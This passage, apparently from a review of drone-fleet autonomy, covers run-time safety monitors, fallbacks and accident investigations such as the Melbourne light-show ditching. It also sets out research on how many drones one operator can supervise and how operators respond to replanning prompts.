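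The researchers tested this in September 2024 on a modified F-16. A human pilot deliberately flew it at an invisible fence and at the altitude limits, and the aircraft stayed within both in every test that included them. The measured load exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved in a more complicated way than the mathematical model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the system left the pilot some control there.

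The F-16 tests involved one aircraft and no replanning, but a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a planner that makes bad proposals. Filters like this one also suit missions with many rules. According to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), they can enforce several limits together, while switching monitors generally handle one or a few at a time.

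### Limits that matter for a fleet

A fixed boundary is the easiest limit to monitor because it does not move. Separation between aircraft is harder to monitor. Hobbs and colleagues use 30 metres between two aircraft as an example. Suppose two quadcopters approach each other head-on at 10 metres per second each, take a second to react and brake at 4 metres per second squared. Each needs 22.5 metres to stop, so to stay 30 metres apart they must start reacting when they are 75 metres apart. If only one brakes, the gap is 17.5 metres when it stops, and the other drone is still approaching. A separation monitor therefore depends on what the other aircraft will do, and that aircraft may be changing its own plan.

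How much battery a drone must keep depends on its route. Suppose drone C has nine minutes of battery left, is four minutes from its landing site and must land with two minutes to spare. It can fly up to a minute and a half further out, so a new plan that sends it to a house two minutes further away breaks the reserve, although nothing looks wrong when the planner proposes it. A fixed warning at 15% would come too late, because 15% is three minutes for a drone that can fly for 20, and C would be at least four minutes from home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that earlier run-time assurance work has focused on collisions and similar dangers to the vehicle, and it adds a check that the remaining budget is enough to finish the mission.

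If the radio link fails, the drone needs a response it can carry out without instructions. It can hold its position, land where it is, return to the launch site, or continue with its existing objectives as the CODE aircraft did. The best choice depends on the mission, but the designers should make it before take-off so that the other drones can plan around an aircraft they can't contact. If B loses contact behind a ridge and its rule is to climb to 80 metres and fly straight home, A and C can stay off that route without hearing from B.

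The rule should also treat the link to the operator differently from the links between aircraft. Liu and Zhang's delivery drones were rarely in radio range of one another, so if each had gone home whenever it lost contact with the others, the mission would have ended almost at once.

### When safe fallbacks get in each other's way

A fallback that would keep a lone drone out of a no-fly zone can make it collide with another drone. Two of the fixed-wing drones from the boundary example might fly side by side towards the zone, 100 metres apart and on slightly converging courses. Each monitor starts a turn in time and picks the shorter way round, as the F-16's fallback did. Both drones turn inwards and collide after about four and a half seconds. If both turned right at the same moment, they would stay about 100 metres apart. So the fallbacks need common rules, or each monitor has to check its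 own fallback against those of its neighbours. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a method for aircraft flying in formation, makes such checks possible by attaching a backup path to every path the planner proposes.

Returning home causes similar trouble because every drone heads for the same place. Three drones can each have their own return height, but 500 light-show drones stacked 1.5 metres apart would need a column about 750 metres tall.

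On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its findings in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The drones flew a fixed programme without replanning, so the accident is evidence about fallbacks rather than planners.

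The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 on the ground, and the pilot in command knew that the wind at show height was probably stronger. Ten seconds after the launch command, the control computer showed 8 metres per second, and the reading later climbed to 18.5. The reading appeared in a corner of the screen with no alarm, and neither pilot knew the software displayed it. Drones drifted out of position and hit one another, and at least 11 crossed the electronic fence.

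The pilot then ordered the fleet to hold position. The motors could not do this in that wind and still provide enough lift, so most of the drones sank into the harbour. The computer lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds. Holding position and the show itself both failed because they relied on the wind staying within the limit. Calling the whole fleet home would probably not have saved it. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, and the ATSB says such an order was likely to cause multiple collisions.

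The protection for bystanders had the same weakness. The company's rules required at least 70 metres between the fence and the public at the planned height. The pilot had left roughly 50 metres between the fence and a public jetty, and the investigators calculated that wind at twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres.

The ATSB lists several contributing factors, including the decision to launch in wind close to the limit, the failure to send up a single drone first to test the wind, and the pilot's heavy workload. It also thinks the pilot probably felt pressure to go ahead. It recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alarm and that the company make sure all its pilots understand new software before using it.

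A fence must also be in the right place to protect people. In Orlando in December 2024, drones collided during another 500-drone show, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the fence too close to the audience. The company had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of its usual 1 metre. The pilot let the remaining drones finish, judging this safer than pausing the show and recovering them in the air. The report is preliminary and does not give an official cause.

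Several aircraft can also fail together because they all lack the same information, so a second drone is a poor backup if it flies with the same out-of-date map. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* describes two delivery drones in Arizona that struck the same crane in October 2025, one after the other. Workers had put the crane up that morning, about two hours before the first impact.

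### Guarded Swarms

In most designs the monitor is also software, so a fault or an intruder that corrupts the planner may corrupt the monitor too. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which a separate safety board on each vehicle can block any command. The board uses only the vehicle's own sensors, without regard to the mission, and blocks commands when an obstacle is too close, the vehicle tilts too far or the battery runs low.

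The tests simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast, with real autopilot software flying the drones. The researchers tried four attacks. In the first, they forged a mission that sent a drone towards a building. In the second, they tampered with the drone's task software, which turns missions into flight commands, so that it flew the drone towards a building and ignored the board.

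| Attack | What enforces the board's decision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Forged mission | The drone's task software | 0 of 10 |
| Forged mission | An independent gate before the autopilot | 0 of 10 |
| Tampered task software | The drone's task software | 10 of 10 |
| Tampered task software | An independent gate before the autopilot | 0 of 10 |

The board detected the building in every run, so the outcome depended on whether the tampered software could ignore that detection. With the gate in place, the drone stopped an average of 5.9 metres from the building. There were no collisions in ten runs, but that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 28%.

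A drone approaching at 5 metres per second needs about 4 metres to stop, so the researchers set the drones' boards to block commands at 10 metres. The default of 1.5 metres would not have left enough room to stop.

In the third attack, the researchers fed the system false sensor reports of an intruder. The software accepted the reports in every run but issued a mission only when the supervisor, simulated by a script, authorised one.

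The board failed in the fourth attack, when the researchers interfered with its clock. When they held the clock at zero, the board could not determine how old its sensor readings were, so it blocked every command and a healthy drone stayed on the ground. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the board kept using old readings after the sensors had stopped. Borghoff and colleagues recommend an independent timer on the board itself.

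The other failure was a collision between the two drones, which was not a planned test. Each time the sensors confirmed the intruder, the software issued a new mission, and the dispatcher sent the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both drones ended up flying to the same target. Their boards were working, but each drone's distance sensor was a single forward-pointing beam, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. After the impact, the board detected the excessive tilt, but it could only command the autopilot to hold position, which does not right an overturned drone. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

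All of this happened on one computer. The main promise of the design is that a physical board would survive an attack on the drone's whole computing system, and only hardware tests can show whether it would.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a design meets a stated requirement in every situation its mathematical model allows. For task allocation, engineers can use model checking, in which software explores every state the design can reach. Suppose three drones share three landing pads, and each drone is either in the air or on a pad. Of the 64 possible combinations, 30 put at least two drones on the same pad. The software starts with all the drones in the air, applies the landing rules in every possible order, and checks that none of those 30 can occur. Borghoff and colleagues mention a landing system that uses model checking for this purpose. With 20 drones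 and 20 pads there are nearly 3 × 10²⁶ combinations, so engineers usually have to simplify the model.

In a different kind of proof, about avoidance, Singletary and colleagues show that an aircraft that starts inside the safe set stays there whatever the pilot commands, as long as the fallback always ends in a condition the aircraft can maintain indefinitely. The proof treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. The wind in Melbourne, at more than twice the limit, would have been that kind of difference.

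The proof also needs to allow for imperfect sensors and for a planner that tries again after a refusal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that standard analyses usually consider one proposal per decision. Suppose a monitor with noisy sensors wrongly passes one unsafe plan in a hundred. If a planner submits 50 unsafe plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. A replanning system can easily generate 50 alternatives, so an error rate measured on single proposals may greatly understate the risk.

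A proof covers only the requirements that were written down. CBBA provably gives each task to at most one aircraft if its conditions hold, but it would not have prevented the collision in Guarded Swarms if the surrounding software had presented each new sighting of the intruder as a new task. The specification assumed but did not state that repeated missions against one target should count as one, and the researchers found the gap only by running the system.

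### How far a limit answers the operator's worry

If a monitor reliably keeps the drones out of the helicopter's zone, a fire commander can approve a new plan without checking every route against that zone, which helps when there are ten seconds to decide. But the monitor would also pass a plan that visits the care home last, or one in which no drone takes off, because neither breaks a limit.

The fallback can also do harm. Grounding a drone with a faulty clock avoids the risk of a crash, but someone stranded on a roof may be waiting for that drone. A planner that needs the monitor to step in on every flight is a bad one, even if there has never been an accident. Operators should therefore see how often the monitor steps in, as well as whether the aircraft came back.

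The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* partly judges the plan itself by checking whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints. A similar monitor in the valley could reject any plan that leaves a house unvisited after fifteen minutes. If a planner that minimises distance left a drone on the ground and this made a visit late, the monitor would reject the plan. Someone would still have to decide whether fifteen minutes is the right limit.

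## How many aircraft one person can supervise

A monitor that keeps every plan within its limits saves the operator some checking time, which can be used to supervise more aircraft. The number of extra aircraft depends on how often each one needs the operator's attention, and for how long.

### The fan-out estimate

Engineers call the number of vehicles that one person can control effectively the fan-out. The usual estimate comes from research on ground robots and uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long an aircraft performs acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance. While one aircraft flies unattended, the operator can deal with others in turn until the first needs attention again. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, so

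aircraft per operator = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If each drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise five, because there is time to deal with four others while the first flies on its own.

This assumes that the drones need help strictly in turn and that the operator notices each one at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an aircraft spends waiting for attention:

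aircraft per operator = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

With 30 seconds of waiting, the same operator can supervise only three drones. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not realised that it needs help. Queues will form even if the operator notices everything, because requests tend to bunch together. The figures below come from a standard queueing model in which the times vary randomly around averages of 120 and 30 seconds.

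| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds |
| 6 | 88% | 54 seconds |

Waiting time therefore depends on the size of the fleet, so a designer cannot measure it with two drones and use the same number for six. Any time a drone waits unnoticed adds to this waiting time.

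### The 70% limit

Utilisation is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic fan-out formula does not include this limit. Five drones that need 30 seconds each, in perfect rotation, keep the operator busy for all 150 seconds of every cycle. In the queueing example, a 70% limit would allow at most four drones.

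Busy operators probably do worse partly because they have no time left to look for problems that no alarm has reported. But 70% utilisation is a rule of thumb from simulations, and Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it lumps different kinds of work together. Utilisation should also include time spent watching and thinking, which is hard to record. It also depends on how often the planner prompts the operator for a decision, and MIT researchers have compared prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

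### Simulations with four aircraft

Some of the best-known evidence on waiting comes from Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulator at MIT. Earlier work had suggested that the type of vehicle matters a great deal. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that Navy personnel had managed up to 12 simulated missiles, which needed no help to stay in the air and never had to land.

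They also summarise two experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones. In one, performance under manual control fell sharply as drones were added, and management by consent, where the software acts only if the operator approves, worked best. In the other, management by consent and management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator vetoes it, gave similar results, apparently because operators carried out the software's proposals themselves before it could act. Operators had more work and performed worse with four drones than with two. Giving them less time to veto an action also raised their workload and lowered their performance.

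The MIT experiment had 12 participants, nine of them officer trainees or serving officers. Each flew two 30-minute missions. In the quieter mission, seven events called for a change of plan, and in the busier one there were thirteen. Three people used each of four displays:

- a table of scheduled times
- a coloured timeline of the same information
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes
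- a timeline with software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it.

Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. When Cummings and Mitchell included all the waiting in the formula, the estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even with the most automated display, so automating the actions did not remove the problem.

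People who left drones waiting unnoticed for longer scored much lower, with a correlation of −0.89. Part of this correlation comes from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

The display that gave advice did worst in the busier mission, although the researchers had expected it to work well. Its software recommended postponing an arrival when two drones would need attention at once, but each postponement could create another clash later. Operators kept trying to perfect the whole schedule and neglected drones that needed them immediately. Cummings and Mitchell also found that operators treated all requests for a delay as equally likely to succeed, because the screen didn't show the odds.

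*Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) added an indicator of those odds and tested two new graphics. One showed how a proposed change would affect a single drone's schedule, and the other the combined effect of several changes on all four drones. The single-drone version improved performance and awareness without noticeably increasing workload. The fleet-wide version worked no better than having neither graphic, probably because operators could not take in everything it showed. This is awkward for fleet planners, whose changes often affect every aircraft.

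The most automated display gave the best scores and the least waiting, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it also led to more attacks on targets that operators had been told to spare. Only eight such mistakes occurred across all four displays, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant. Seven of the eight occurred in the busier mission, so the evidence for a link with a busy mission is stronger than the evidence for a link with automation.

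### When the aircraft share their tasks

The fan-out formula treats a fleet as a set of separate machines. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme consider neglect and interaction times too coarse to predict much of what a vehicle does, and instead model its changes of state. But their model still assumes that the vehicles work independently and that the operator handles them one at a time.

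Neither assumption holds for a fleet that replans together. When drone B lands in the flooded valley, A and C have to take over its houses, so a fault in one aircraft creates work for the operator on all three. An operator can also change all three routes with one instruction, by raising the priority of the care home, and it makes little sense to divide that interaction among the drones.

For such a fleet, a more useful measure is how often a problem needs human judgement. Suppose this happens once in every ten hours that an aircraft flies, and each problem takes the operator five minutes. A hundred aircraft would produce ten problems an hour and keep the operator busy for 50 minutes, or 83% of the time. Limiting the operator's workload to 70% would allow 84 aircraft. If better software reduced the rate to one problem in 50 flight hours, the same workload limit would allow 420. More reliable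 aircraft can therefore increase the number one person can supervise far more than a faster operator can.

This calculation fails when a single cause, such as wind or a lost network, affects every aircraft at once. It also leaves out the time needed to check a new plan, which probably grows with the fleet even if the time needed to give the order does not.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, finds a different fault in the older models. They use one measure, neglect time, for both how long a robot can manage alone and how long a person chooses to leave it alone. An operator who checks a reliable drone every minute gets little benefit from its ability to fly unattended for ten minutes. Perkins's model separates the two times, and in three experiments it predicted the measured fan-out more accurately than the older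 models, which overestimated it.

Perkins also extends the model to operators who command robots in groups. This allows larger teams, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it. Above some team size, commanding groups is the only option. DARPA's OFFSET programme worked towards swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots. An operator who looked at each one for five seconds would need almost 21 minutes to check them all.

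### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pilots know about their drones as a fleet grows. FleetScape is a mixed-reality headset display that shows a miniature city with the drones moving through it. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The drones chose their own routes. The pilots relaunched drones after charging, took over when one lost its GPS signal and could send drones to other parts of a building.

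Each mission lasted seven minutes. The researchers paused it three times, hid the display and asked what was happening and what would happen next.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

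When the number of drones rose from five to ten, the pilots lost track of individual drones, but each drone did almost as much work as before, so a manager who looked only at output would not have noticed the change. Pilot overload may explain part of the drop in output per drone with 15 drones, but some of the drop was unavoidable because the buildings had only 532 inspection points, and 15 drones working at the ten-drone rate would have covered 573.

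With five drones, the pilots had time to improve routes, but with 15, most reacted to alerts and left the rest to the software. One pilot placed extra waypoints before take-off to prevent trouble. Most of the professional pilots thought supervising five drones was realistic for actual flights.

Before the main test, Xu and colleagues had estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from trials in which a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 25 seconds. They call this estimate an upper limit because delays and real danger would lengthen the interactions. Applying the 70% limit would reduce it to about seven, which fits the results reasonably well. But the study had only six pilots, and their scores varied widely, so it doesn't show exactly where the limit is.

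### When the size of the fleet changes

Most experiments keep the number of drones fixed, but real fleets lose and gain aircraft during a mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of such changes, with 16 and 18 members of the public. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

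In the first study, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by at most two between clips. After a small increase, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

The second study used 8 to 24 drones and larger changes in their number. Adding or removing four drones affected workload much as adding or removing two did, but the effects mostly disappeared for changes of eight or more. This time, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh, and they advise designers to add drones gradually.

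Habit may be a simpler explanation for the workload ratings. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as a 3 may also rate 14 drones as a 3. Large changes would break this habit because the difference is obvious. The advice to add drones gradually is still sensible because accuracy fell after large increases, but the ratings add little support for it.

The task also leaves out most of an operator's job. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can usually detect a missing drone. The operator then has to decide what happens to that drone's tasks, so losing a drone during a real mission may increase the workload for a while, even with one fewer to watch.

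### Ratios in everyday use

Light shows have the highest ratios of drones to pilots in civil flying. The Melbourne show had 500 drones under one pilot in command. *Flying multiple drones at once*, a guide from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, lists such shows among the operations in which one pilot may control many drones if the operator holds an approval. The drones follow preset paths, so the pilot has no tasks to reallocate. The pilot decides whether to launch, watches the flight and can stop it.

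The highest published ratio for deliveries is one pilot to 100 aircraft, which Zipline's *An Operator's Experience* (2026) lists among the company's US approvals. Zipline has made more than 2.5 million deliveries, according to Scientific American. The approved ratio is a maximum, and the company does not say how many aircraft a pilot usually has in the air. It makes about 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide. If each flight took 45 minutes and the flights were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 94 aircraft would be flying at any moment, shared among all its pilots in several countries. More would be flying at busy hours, but most pilots probably supervise far fewer than 100 most of the time.

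These pilots spend little time on individual aircraft. Zipline says its pilots can override a flight path because of bad weather or an unexpected aircraft. At Wing, another delivery company, the drones plan their own routes, check their own systems and respond to faults, while pilots oversee whole service areas.

That helps to explain the result of an experiment by Oregon State University and Wing, reported in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024). Pilots supervised 25–30 simulated delivery drones for an hour and then, in another session, 80–100. During each hour, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two did, and finally the weather worsened enough that the pilot was expected to pause deliveries. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements, speech and other signals.

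Overall workload stayed mostly in the normal range and did not differ significantly between fleet sizes. The pilots looked most at the display of crewed air traffic. The lack of a significant difference in workload is plausible for this kind of work, because tripling the number of drones does not triple the number of passing aircraft or storms.

Adams and colleagues go further, claiming that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Only six pilots flew the large fleet, too few to support that claim. They all flew it after an hour of practice with the small one, which could have hidden an increase in workload. None of the planned events was a drone fault. The results support high ratios of drones to pilots when the drones handle their own problems, but provide little evidence about a search in which the operator has to keep changing the plan.

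The legal limit on aircraft per pilot is a separate matter from how many a person can handle.

### Long quiet periods

The more an aircraft can do alone, the less its operator has to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose awareness of a situation when they are bored or complacent, as well as when overloaded. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who has had nothing to do for two hours may suddenly have to work out where every aircraft is, what it was doing and which one needs help first.

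Average utilisation does not show this danger. Suppose a pilot's eight-hour shift is quiet except for one storm, when 40 drones each need 30 seconds of attention at the same time. That is 20 minutes of work, or about 4% of the shift, far below the 70% limit. But the last drone waits more than 19 minutes, even if the pilot understands each situation immediately. Cummings and Mitchell expect some delay while people reorient themselves, but they could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time in their data.

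A sudden demand can overwhelm operators who are supervising only one aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1999 accident in Bosnia in which ice built up on a Predator, a large military drone, and the extra work delayed its operators' response too long. The Wing experiment does not test this danger well, because half of its ten-minute blocks contained a planned event. A better test would have pilots face a storm after several hours with nothing to do.

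Better alerts can help. The FleetScape pilots wanted drones grouped by building, and one wanted the system to report only complex problems. Xu and colleagues suggest ranking alerts by urgency, so that a drone with both a low battery and no GPS signal comes first. But if 40 drones need help at once, the operator can't reach the last one quickly, however the alerts are ranked. The operator needs one command that makes the whole fleet safe, such as Wing's pause. That command has to work in the conditions that caused the emergency, unlike the order to hold position in Melbourne.

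## What operators do when the planner proposes a change

A command that pauses the whole fleet is for emergencies. On an ordinary flight, the operator repeatedly decides whether to accept, edit or ignore a new plan that the planner proposes. Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from OPS-USERS, the MIT simulator in which operators also tried the adjustable planner weights.

### The OPS-USERS simulator

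In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe one operator supervising two search drones, an armed drone and a boat, as in the experiment with adjustable weights. The vehicles search for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. They divide the tasks among themselves by CBBA bidding and can swap them without the operator's approval. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, identifies each target and approves each weapon launch.

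A vehicle with time to spare before its next task can search for new targets. The software divides the map into cells and estimates the probability that each one contains an undetected target. When a vehicle sees a fraction f of a cell, the estimate falls from p to p × (1 − f), so seeing three quarters of a cell lowers an estimate of 20% to 5%. The estimate can rise again later, because a target may move in from a neighbouring cell.

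Each vehicle takes the path most likely to reveal a target, but it plans only four waypoints ahead because computing time grows exponentially with the path's length. It can therefore keep searching nearby cells and leave a distant corner unsearched. The operator can correct this by adding a search task in that corner, which the vehicles then try to fit into their schedules.

When the planner finds a schedule that it scores at least 10% higher than the current one, a button turns green and a tone sounds. The button opens a screen that compares three schedules: the current one in grey, the proposed one in green and the operator's edited version in blue. For each schedule, a shape fills with colour to show how much area the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. The schedule with the fullest shape is the one the planner scores highest.

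To edit the proposal, the operator drags an unassigned task into the middle of the screen. The planner recalculates and updates the blue schedule. If the task does not fit because of fuel, time or more important work, it pops back out. The operator then either accepts a schedule or cancels to keep the current one. This is management by consent, and the operator can test a change before approving it.

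### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how often the software should ask for a decision. After about half an hour of training, 31 people each flew three ten-minute missions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could have offered an improved plan roughly every ten seconds, but the researchers held proposals back to keep the intervals steady.

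Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and led to worse results. More surprisingly, only nine of the 31 operators followed the instruction to review a plan when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Operators who ignored the prompts also requested new plans in rapid succession on their own, which made them busier and worsened the fleet's performance. About 35% of the participants said the planner frustrated them.

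The nine operators who reviewed plans when the software prompted them performed significantly better than the rest. They were not especially compliant, since they changed about a third of the plans they reviewed.

The experiment shows that good operators tended to review plans when prompted, but it does not show that reviewing plans improved their performance or that operators should follow prompts. Participants chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts, and someone already struggling with the mission would have had less time for them. The nine also had different backgrounds from the others. They played more video games than average, and none had military experience.

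Spacing the prompts further apart also makes new tasks wait longer for approval. In the flooded valley, the average wait would reduce the value of a house by 5% with prompts every 120 seconds, and by about 1.3% with prompts every 30 seconds. A designer has to weigh that loss against the mistakes operators make when the software interrupts them twice a minute.

### A comparison with an operator who always agreed

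To find out what people add to the planner, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine operators with a "perfectly obedient" one, played by one person in 27 missions, nine at each prompt rate. This operator opened every proposal and accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never added a search task.

| Measure | Result of the nine compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every prompt rate, and up to 50% better |
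| Area searched | Up to 30% better with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Operators helped judge where to search and when to revisit a place. They did not measurably improve tracking, which depends on rapid calculation and which the planner already managed 79–99% of the time. Destroying targets followed fixed rules. Once an operator labelled a target hostile, the armed drone shadowed it until the order came, and the planner needed no help positioning the drone.

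The nine participants were busy for an average of 44% of the mission, well below the 70% limit, although that figure excludes time spent watching the screen.

The area searched also shows that the human advantage depends on how well the planner does alone. Vehicles search when they have no new tasks, so the obedient operator's fleet covered more ground when approvals came less often. With approvals 120 seconds apart, it covered as much ground as the fleets of the nine, though it still found fewer targets.

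### What the 50% figure measures

The 50% difference is the largest at any of the three prompt rates, and it comes from only nine of the 31 participants. The researchers picked these nine by how they responded to prompts, and left out the other 22 because the nine had done significantly better. Picking them this way is less misleading than taking the top nine scores, but the figure still describes only what good operators can add. A fire service that puts its staff in charge of drones will probably also have operators like the other 22.

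Using only one person as the obedient operator is a lesser problem, because the role involved no decisions and a short script could have filled it. The larger problem is that this person differed from the nine in two ways, by neither editing proposals nor adding search tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which difference accounts for the extra targets found. The search tasks seem more likely, because they make up for the planner looking only four waypoints ahead. If so, a planner that looked further ahead might find many of the same targets without help.

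*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) made a fairer comparison by including all 48 participants in a later OPS-USERS experiment, whether or not they followed prompts. They covered 63.0% of the area on average, 12% more than the 56.2% covered by accepting every proposal. The best result was 85.0%, but in 16 of the 96 missions the operator did worse than someone who accepted everything. The missions were longer than in 2010 and the software had changed, so the 12% is not strictly comparable with the earlier 30%, but it is the better guide to what an ordinary participant contributes.

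The simulator may also understate what an expert contributes. Participants received some intelligence by text message, but they lacked a fire commander's local knowledge, such as which building in the valley is the care home. One edit based on that knowledge could matter more than any amount of extra searching.

Clare reanalysed the missions from the experiment with adjustable weights and found that operators tried out a change to 17% of proposals at the start and about a third after five minutes. The share of time they were busy fell from 60% to 30% over the mission. They may have edited more because they had more time, or because they had learned what the planner tends to get wrong. The first few minutes may matter most in a real emergency, but operators in these missions questioned the plan least during that time.

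### Letting operators set the pace

Because so many people had ignored the fixed prompts, the researchers let the next group adjust them. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes an experiment in which 29 operators could set the interval between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. Each operator flew three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

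The operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, and its initial setting strongly influenced the settings they used. The median setting over the whole mission was 30 seconds in missions that began at 30, 45 in those that began at 45, and 93 in those that began at 120. Operators were most likely to change the 120-second setting, usually because they wanted prompts sooner.

On average, how often operators opened the comparison screen did not depend on the starting rate of the prompts. This may explain why Maere and Clare (2010) report that operators favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with. Their paper, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment. Operators seem to have had their own preferred pace for looking at plans, though many left the prompt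 interval near its original setting. Habits varied more between operators when prompts started at 120-second intervals, with some replanning rapidly and others rarely.

Operators found the fewest targets and had the poorest tracking in missions that started at 30 seconds. The reason is unclear, since they reviewed plans about equally often at every starting rate. The frequent tones may have distracted them. The missions also differed, and if each was paired with one starting rate, differences in difficulty could explain part of the result, although Clare and colleagues describe the missions as similarly hard.

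Workload had depended on the starting rate when the intervals were fixed, but it did not when operators had the dial. Operators who started at 30 or 45 seconds tended to slow the prompts down, and those who started at 120 tended to speed them up. However, the dial did not improve overall performance. More than a third of the missions ran entirely on the researchers' initial setting, so designers should put at least as much thought into the default as into the dial.

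### Sharing the allocation while drones drop out

OPS-USERS assumes that vehicles keep working, so these experiments leave out vehicle failure, one of the most common reasons for a new plan. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues tested what people do when drones drop out. A British fire service and a disaster-relief organisation advised them on the design of the displays. The 40 participants came from university departments, and 26 of them were computer science undergraduates.

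They worked in pairs with six simulated drones. One person allocated the tasks, while the other watched the drones' cameras and labelled the targets. Each map had 20 targets. Each pair flew four missions of up to ten minutes, two with manual allocation and two with shared allocation. In one mission of each type, three drones dropped out at unpredictable moments.

In the shared version, the planner uses a decentralised method called max-sum. The drones exchange messages with a base station about how much each assignment would add to the team's result until they settle on an allocation. An operator who disagrees can pin a drone to a task. The software then deletes that drone's other options and reallocates the rest of the fleet around it. OPS-USERS does not allow this, and 35% of the 48 people in Clare's experiment wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves.

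| Average result | Manual, no drop-outs | Shared, no drop-outs | Manual, drop-outs | Shared, drop-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones assigned by hand | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Workload, as the operator rated it | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

People used the planner's suggestions. When drones dropped out, pairs with shared allocation clicked about 32 fewer times per mission than with manual allocation and completed more tasks, averaging 5.9 compared with 2.6. The results varied widely, so a few pairs probably account for much of the gap in completed tasks. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, except for tasks that consisted of flying to a single point. Shared allocation did not help pairs find more targets, with or without drop-outs.

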